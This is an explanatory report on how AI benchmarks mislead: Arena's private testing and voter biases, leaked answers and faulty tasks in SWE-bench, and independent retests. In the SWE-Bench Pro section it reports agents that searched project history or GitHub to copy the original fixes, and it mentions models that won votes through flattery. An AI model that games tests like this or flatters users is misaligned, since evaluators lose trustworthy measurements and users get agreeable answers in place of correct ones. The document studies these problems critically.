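On Arena's scale, raising a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be a gain of about 200 points. A leading developer could hardly expect that much, because it can already train on plenty of conversations with its own users. The experiment also depends on an AI judge. Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings across existing models, but that doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on Arena-Hard would gain as much with human voters. The MMLU results are more telling because they suggest that much of the gain was specific to Arena.

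Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few contests. Other co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The Cohere employees' commercial interest is a reason to check the paper's interpretations, such as counting real improvement as bias, but it matters less for the number of private models, which Arena did not dispute.

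### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of the rest. It wrote that the 100-point gain came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points calculated for identical models. Singh and colleagues' formula, *σ*√(2 ln *N*), gives 18 because it is an approximation that runs too high for numbers of this size. Arena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is therefore more accurate.

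Arena added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is also largely right, if "better" means that Arena's voters prefer it. The experimental Maverick was better in that sense, but that didn't help most people who tried the released version, which was a different model.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence that their rankings would differ. The margins do overlap, but a developer that publishes the higher of the two scores still benefits.

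Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the system had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of these were entries for Singh and colleagues' own experiments. Arena also said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. In the same reply, however, it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had not been fully clear. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from universities.

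The dispute over open models is mostly about which models count as open. Arena wrote that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. The published study counts Llama and similar models in a separate category, and the two categories add up to 38.6%. Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, which it said made the site more pleasant to use. It also objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human votes, and so cannot support a claim about Arena itself.

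Arena had first responded that it published a score only for the model that a developer released. Willison found this disappointing because a company could still try dozens of versions, choose the one with the highest score and drop the others, and the public would lose useful information about how good the company's models usually were. The response is also hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which took second place without being released.

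### The rules since then

Arena began to rewrite its rules within a month. The table compares LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, dated 27 May 2025, with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| | May 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests of several versions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score of a model that was tested privately | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if more than ten models were in testing at once | "Preliminary" until it has enough new votes, whatever the number of versions |
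| How often models appear | New models and the top ten appear more often | Usually equal, with adjustments |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
| Votes open to the public | All votes behind the leaderboard, from July 2025 | A fraction of the data |

The warning label now applies more widely, but the policy no longer states how many new votes a model needs. New votes would only dilute a lucky score, so if Arena combined 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the boost from luck would remain. Arena could avoid this by discarding the old votes, and it has done so at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

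Other changes address the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

Since July 2025, Arena's rating calculation has also given less weight to votes between models that appear often, which should stop frequent appearances from distorting the scores. However, the developers of those models still collect extra prompts. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still listed new and leading models as ones that might appear more often. The current version refers only to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

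Singh and colleagues' most urgent request was a ban on withdrawing scores, which Arena has not adopted. A developer can still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw any it dislikes. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many versions were tested before the one on the leaderboard, so readers cannot tell how much of its score to attribute to luck.

### What wins a vote

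Even a perfectly measured rating shows only which answers voters prefer, and they may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it looks thorough. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, citing cases where voters chose an impressive-looking answer over an accurate one. But Surge made the judgments itself and competes with Arena for developers' money, so the 52% figure is weak evidence.

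A larger study comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French-language conversations. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.) They added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as terms separate from the models' ratings. Researchers at Arena had introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting in 2024.

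Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 52.6% chance instead of 50%. The same increase in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in vocabulary variety with 17%. The results for bold and vocabulary were the most consistent when the researchers changed their method. Length, lists and headings tend to occur together, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

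These effects are small for a single vote but can change a model's rank substantially. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and style-adjusted rankings with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one was a better measure of ability. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for style may also remove some differences in quality. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. Showing people the same answer with and without bold text would give better evidence of how formatting affects their votes than comparing votes on different answers.

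Neither study measured flattery. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief to a correct one. Flattery plausibly wins votes on Arena too, but the people they studied were not Arena users, and the size of any effect there is unknown.

Arena has found two other biases among its own voters. In 2026 it began to turn some ordinary conversations with one model into contests between two. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now adjusts its ratings to correct for both biases. On Compar:IA, an answer's position on the left or right had no measurable effect on votes.

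Some voters may also be trying to influence the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings. It also shows that removing just 0.003% of the votes can change them. The researchers picked the votes that mattered most, so random losses would have much less effect. Their result mainly reflects how close the leading models are. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with unusual voting patterns. Beside each model's rank, it now also gives the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow.

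### A referee paid by the players

The academic project became a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 dispute. In September it began selling AI Evaluations to developers and other businesses, a service that analyzes in detail how models perform, using visitors' votes and conversations. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

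Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income is less predictable than subscriptions. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

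Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, a problem TechCrunch pointed out in its headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena also sells developers detailed accounts of what its voters like. A developer that trains its next model to match those preferences can rise in the ranking without any favour from Arena.

The company's defence is that it would lose its business if people stopped trusting it. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a market research report, argues that because the paid service uses the same votes and methods as the public ranking, any suspicion that customers get better treatment would reduce the value of what they are buying. Arena also presents neutrality as its purpose. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it argued when announcing the October funding that the world needs a neutral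 third party to test how AI behaves in real use.

This is a good argument against selling places on the leaderboard, since a rival could expose the practice and that would ruin the company. It is weaker against decisions that outsiders can hardly see, such as how often a model appears, how many private tests a customer gets or which voting habits Arena corrects for. Credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the borrowers they rate, also said their reputations kept them honest, but before 2008 they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Arena also faces less competition since Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public votes, closed in March 2026.

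Nobody has shown that payment affected a ranking. The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end in April 2025, five months before Arena began to sell evaluations, so the unequal treatment the paper describes cannot have been a reward for buying them. Later results show no obvious commercial pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI's models took several of the top places on a new index of how safely AI agents behave, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. But earlier that year, TechCrunch reported that Claude led Arena's expert rankings for legal and medical work, although Anthropic was not among the customers LMArena had named in January.

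Arena has published the software that calculates its public ratings, so outsiders could check the ratings if they had every vote. LMArena promised in May 2025 to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. The current policy still says that anyone can audit the ranking with public data, but it commits Arena to releasing only "a fraction" of what it collects.

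## Leaked answers and faulty tasks: the SWE-bench benchmarks

Arena's ratings depend on what voters like. Coding benchmarks avoid that problem because a program runs the model's code and records whether it works. But the answers to a fixed test can leak into training data, and the grading program can reject correct code or accept faulty code. All three problems occurred in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that developers long treated as the standard measure of coding skill.

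### How answers get into training data

A developer can contaminate its model by accident, because language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, and many benchmarks take their tasks from the same sources. Suppose volunteers fix a bug in Django, a popular tool for building websites. The corrected code stays in later versions of Django, other programmers copy it into their own projects, and the release notes describe the change. A model that trains on any of this can learn the answer to a task built from that bug, even if nobody at the company has looked at the benchmark.

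Developers try to filter benchmarks out of their training data, with partial success. Some benchmark files include a "canary string", a unique marker that helps developers find and delete them. The marker doesn't help them find a Django fix that was already online in many unmarked copies. In the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it had filtered out the images from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, but that most of the questions and answers still appeared in its training text.

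Developers can also deliberately train models on tasks that resemble the benchmark's. A company might collect thousands of bug fixes from outside the benchmark, put them in the same format and reward the model whenever its code passes. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, lists practice on similar tasks and overlap with the test data as separate reasons for a rising score. Unlike memorising answers, such practice also helps on new tasks in the same format.

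### How to detect a leak

One way to find a leak is to ask a model for something it could hardly produce without having seen the answer. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models a bug report without the project's code and asked which file needed fixing. They named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, but did substantially worse on tasks from other benchmarks. Some of this accuracy may come from legitimate familiarity with a project, since a model trained on a lot of Django code can guess where its login code is. The lower accuracy on other benchmarks makes memorisation more likely, unless the models were less familiar with those projects.

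Researchers also compare a model's scores on tasks it has probably seen with its scores on tasks it probably hasn't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming exercises. They found a score gap of 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most similar to the training data and those least similar to it. Common exercises may also be easier, which would explain part of the gap. A difference in difficulty may also partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on recent software flaws than on older ones.

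Rewriting the questions largely avoids this problem. Anthropic altered 100 CharXiv items so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Mythos Preview's training data contained the original answers, but they apparently did little to raise its score, so finding a leak does not prove that the leak inflated a score.

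That kind of rewriting was impossible for most of MMMU-Pro, a test with many textbook images. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in its training data and could not estimate the effect, so it left out the score and explained why in the system card.

*AgentSeal*, an audit of one of the SWE-bench benchmarks, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that an answer is public, that it is in a model's training data, and that the model memorised it. Outsiders can check whether an answer is public and test for memorisation, but usually only the developer can inspect the training data.

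### How SWE-bench grades a model

Researchers including Carlos Jimenez and John Yang introduced SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It does not see the tests used to grade its work.

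Those tests come from the programmers who made the original fix. Some fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, so they show whether the problem is gone. Others pass on both versions and show whether the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if it passes every test of both kinds.

A test written for one particular fix may reject another that works just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove tasks with faults like this. OpenAI had 93 programmers examine 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, compared with 16% of the original. OpenAI warned even then that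 models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, and it described its audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

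The engineers found material faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool recognise the type labels in Python code. The tests load a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately.

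In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One of these tasks came from a fix for three problems in a mathematics program. The description given to the model covers only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found 82 faulty, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. That figure is the share of audited tasks, which were all difficult for o3 and so the most likely to have faults. The true figure for the whole benchmark may be higher than 16.4%, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Any overly lenient tests would probably be among those, because a model passes them easily.

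If a share *f* of a benchmark's tasks is faulty and a model fails all of them, its score can be no higher than 1 − *f*. A model with a higher score *s* must have earned at least

*s* − (1 − *f*)

on faulty tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, *f* is 0.164, so a model that failed all 82 could reach at most 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was only 2.7 points below that, or about 13 tasks.

### How a leak helps with an unfair test

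Models were passing some of the faulty tasks, though. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In the case Huxiu recounted, the model recalled the name of a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out.

A model that has not memorized the original fix has to guess such a name, while a model trained on the release notes may have memorized it. Suppose two models are equally good at programming and each solves 397 of the 418 tasks without a known fault. One passes none of the faulty tasks and scores 79.4%. The other passes 20 of them because it has memorized the missing details, and scores 83.4%, four points higher.

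Leads of about that size decided the ranking at the time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat reported scores of 80.9% for it, 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible for GPT-5.2 to solve are worth 6.2 percentage points.

OpenAI then checked for leaks across the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task and its original fix, and allowed it 15 turns to get details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix from only the task's identifier.

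GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had done so in the strongest cases. The published examples are convincing evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the answers. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the examples don't show which developer benefited most.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

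### Scores above the limit

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores. In April 2026 it reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, and in June R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for its successor, Mythos 5. Both scores are well above 83.6%. If OpenAI's auditors were right about the 82 tasks, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of them and Mythos 5 at least 59.

Anthropic tested whether memorisation could explain Mythos Preview's results. It had a model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory, ignoring similarities any competent programmer would produce. Another check looked for comments copied word for word. Anthropic removed every task on which these checks flagged any of the Claude models in the comparison and recalculated the scores. At a strict setting, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's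 lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that leaked answers contributed little to the 93.9% score. A model that remembers only the function name the tests require can write the rest of the solution itself, so the solution may look original. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks that the company's checks flagged.

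The high scores have other possible explanations. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might solve some of them by working out an unstated requirement from a project's conventions. OpenAI's auditors may also have been too strict in some cases. Readers cannot tell from the published scores how much each of these contributed.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more resistant to leaks. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and launch announcements normally use the 731 that are public. Scale AI took these public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. It expected developers to leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble.

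*AgentSeal* points out that a licence cannot stop copies of the code from spreading. When OpenAI repeated its recall test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Anthropic's system card describes SWE-Bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but the memorisation checks in the same document flagged at least 8% of its tasks at the strict setting. Some of those were probably false alarms, since Anthropic chose that setting to catch as many cases as possible.

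Agents could also find answers during the test. A software project usually comes with a record of every change to its code, and in some versions of SWE-Bench Pro that record included the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched this history or looked online for the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own runs. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

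The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for part of the rise, but different test settings may also have contributed. Scale AI measured the 23.3% using one harness for all models, while the 80.3% is Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

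Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. This is unsurprising because Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, built the tasks in a similar way, from changes programmers had made to existing projects. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or misled the model. These faults lower scores unless a model knows or guesses what the tests require.

Other tests checked too little, which raises scores. Suppose a task asks for a program that reads dates in three formats, but the tests cover only one. Code that handles only that format would pass, even though it fails on the other two.

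The formula for SWE-bench Verified applies here too. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. The table shows this calculation for each of OpenAI's counts of broken tasks.

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Highest score without them | Least that a score of 80.3% owes to them |
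|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 30% | 70% | 10.3 points |
| Software engineers | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

Lenient tests cannot explain all of these points. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of those tasks, it earned at least 5 points by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents', on tasks with unfair tests or defective descriptions. To pass them, it must have guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required. These figures are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task.

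OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, five months after making it.

### Who gains when a benchmark is retired

Anthropic was ahead on both benchmarks when OpenAI stopped using them. In February, OpenAI quoted a record of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, held by Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI then briefly did well on the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where its GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53.4%. By June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 80.3%.

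The second audit came out on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, it scored 72.7%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 69.7%. A buyer who followed OpenAI's advice to be careful with SWE-Bench Pro would have relied more on other tests, on which OpenAI did better.

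After the February audit, The Decoder raised the possibility that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. However, OpenAI began that audit with evidence against its own GPT-5.2, and it published examples of faulty tasks that any programmer can check. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for its own reasons. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also kept the benchmark in its launch table, which shows Sol 15.7 points behind Mythos 5.

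The faults are real whatever OpenAI's motive was. But a company has more reason to look for faults in a test when it is losing than when it is winning, and Anthropic had good reason to keep reporting tests that it led.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Doing so could have settled much of the doubt, because anyone with the models' results could then have recalculated the scores without the broken tasks. Mythos 5 led Sol by about 115 tasks, and about 219 tasks were broken, so the broken tasks could account for all of the lead or none of it. The same uncertainty affects Opus 4.8's lead of about 77 tasks over GPT-5.5, which PitchBook's analysts cited in their assessment of Anthropic. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with a record of checks like OpenAI's.

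### Footnotes and replacements

Both companies had begun attaching warnings to their SWE-bench scores before the second audit. OpenAI's April 2026 launch table for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro row, with a note that Ganhotra quotes as "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in that row, so the warning cast doubt on a rival's lead, but it also applied to OpenAI's score.

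Anthropic says in a footnote to its launch post for Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version, and that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds without them. This is more informative than OpenAI's note because Anthropic had measured the effect. But Anthropic gives no score for the remaining tasks, and a comparison of two Claude models doesn't help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

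By September, OpenAI had dropped SWE-bench from its launch tables. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, two versions of FrontierCode, an internal test and the coding index from Artificial Analysis. That index draws on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to follow a project's conventions and write clean code that its maintainers could accept. OpenAI said the instructions resembled those in its Codex product and that it had not tuned them for the test. With these instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 64.9%.

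Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 5 in July with Frontier-Bench and CursorBench, as Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports. The company behind the Cursor coding tool owns CursorBench and, according to Ganhotra, also used it to advertise its own model, Composer 2.5. As with OpenAI's internal tests, nobody outside the company can count CursorBench's faulty tasks.

Developers also still report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. In September 2026, Morph, which sells coding tools, found a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of developers' own figures. If OpenAI's estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken is right, at least 19.9 of those points come from broken tasks, which means Opus 5.5 passed at least about two thirds of them.

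## What independent retests show

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro is its developer's own figure. An independent rerun can show whether the score is reproducible, but not whether the model would still beat its rivals on new tasks or do better work for customers, because leaked answers and faulty tasks can raise the rerun's score as much as the original. Researchers have studied these three questions separately, and the answers differ.

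### Repeating the developers' tests

Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with the published scores of eight models, each from a different developer. It gives every model the same prompt, uses each model's default temperature and averages 16 runs for most of them.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
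|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The Mistral figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. The other seven are the developers' own. No gap is larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

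This comparison is more lenient than it looks, however, because most of a standard error of 2 or 3 points comes from the choice of questions. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so only the randomness in the model's answers should separate their scores. If a model always gives the same answer to 158 of the 198 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the other 40 right, the standard error of a single run is √(40 × ¼)/198, or 1.6 points. By that measure, Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points is nearly two standard errors.

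Six of the seven developer-reported figures are also higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If differences in either direction were equally likely, the developers' figures would be higher in six or more of seven cases about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' figures run slightly high, and strong evidence against these developers having added five or ten points to the scores in the table.

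The table does not confirm every score the developers published. Epoch AI included only the best model it had tested from each developer, so the table leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its ten-point gap.

Coding tests leave more room for disagreement because the model needs a harness. CAIS reran five models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives a model a command line and no special tools. It also ran the three OpenAI models with Codex, OpenAI's own software.

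| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, common harness | CAIS, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | not run |

With Codex, the OpenAI models scored within 0.3 to 3.7 points of the published results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same model can differ enough to make gaps of that size unremarkable. CAIS also blocked the models from looking up the original fixes, which may have lowered their scores by a few points.

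With the common harness, three of the five gaps between reported and retested scores are too large to be explained by chance. All three are for OpenAI models and range from 7 to 16 points. The two Claude models scored about as well as Anthropic had reported, or slightly better.

Which company's model came first also depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures, but Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 points on the common harness. Although OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures were both close to reproducible, they were not measured under equal conditions.

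Testing models under the same conditions can still be unfair, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed. OpenAI's models consistently do better in Codex than in a common harness, by as much as 25 points for the older GPT-5. The Codex result matters more to a customer who will use Codex, but someone building their own agent software would learn more from the common harness.

### Whether the order holds on new tasks

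Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that people should look at how benchmarks rank models rather than at the scores themselves. In his summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that the order of the models often does. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

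The idea is easier to see with a simplified formula. Suppose a model's score on a test is

score = *a* + *p* − *d*

where *a* is the model's general ability, *p* is how well its training prepared it for this kind of test, and *d* is the test's difficulty. When we subtract Model B's score from Model A's, the difficulty cancels out:

score<sub>A</sub> − score<sub>B</sub> = (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

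A harder test lowers both scores and leaves the order alone, as long as both models are equally prepared.

Image recognition models were more or less comparable because everyone trained them on the same photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but they finished in nearly the same order. Moritz Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

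Language models don't meet this condition, because each developer chooses its own training data. If Model A is 3 points better in general but Model B's training adds 5 points on a familiar test, B will score 2 points higher than A on that test and 3 points lower on an unfamiliar one. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for including more material that resembles popular tests, and they stress that it is not cheating. On MMLU, newer models scored higher than older ones trained at the same scale. After the researchers adjusted for this preparation, accuracy rose with scale in the same way for both groups, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

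Hardt's remedy is to prepare every model equally before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave each model extra training on each benchmark's practice questions, which produced 1,464 trained versions, then tested these on held-back questions.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, disagreement fell from about 24% of model pairs to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the models quite differently at first (τ = 0.55) but largely agreed afterwards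 (0.84).

The extra training seems to have uncovered existing differences between the models, rather than creating this agreement by making them more alike. Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, which have had no training as assistants, this measure matched the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, the match was much weaker, at 0.51.

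The bigger limitation is which models the experiment could use. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the largest was 200 times the size of the smallest. Benchmarks can produce similar rankings of models that differ this much and still rank five leading models of similar ability differently. Some commercial developers do not easily allow outsiders to train their models further, so the experiment is hard to repeat on the models compared in launch announcements. The experiment also measures a model's potential, which matters to a company that will adapt the model to its own work. Most buyers will use a model as sold and need to know how it performs now, including the effects of its preparation.

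Many newer benchmarks have no practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead. This brought the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together and did not change two other rankings that already agreed.

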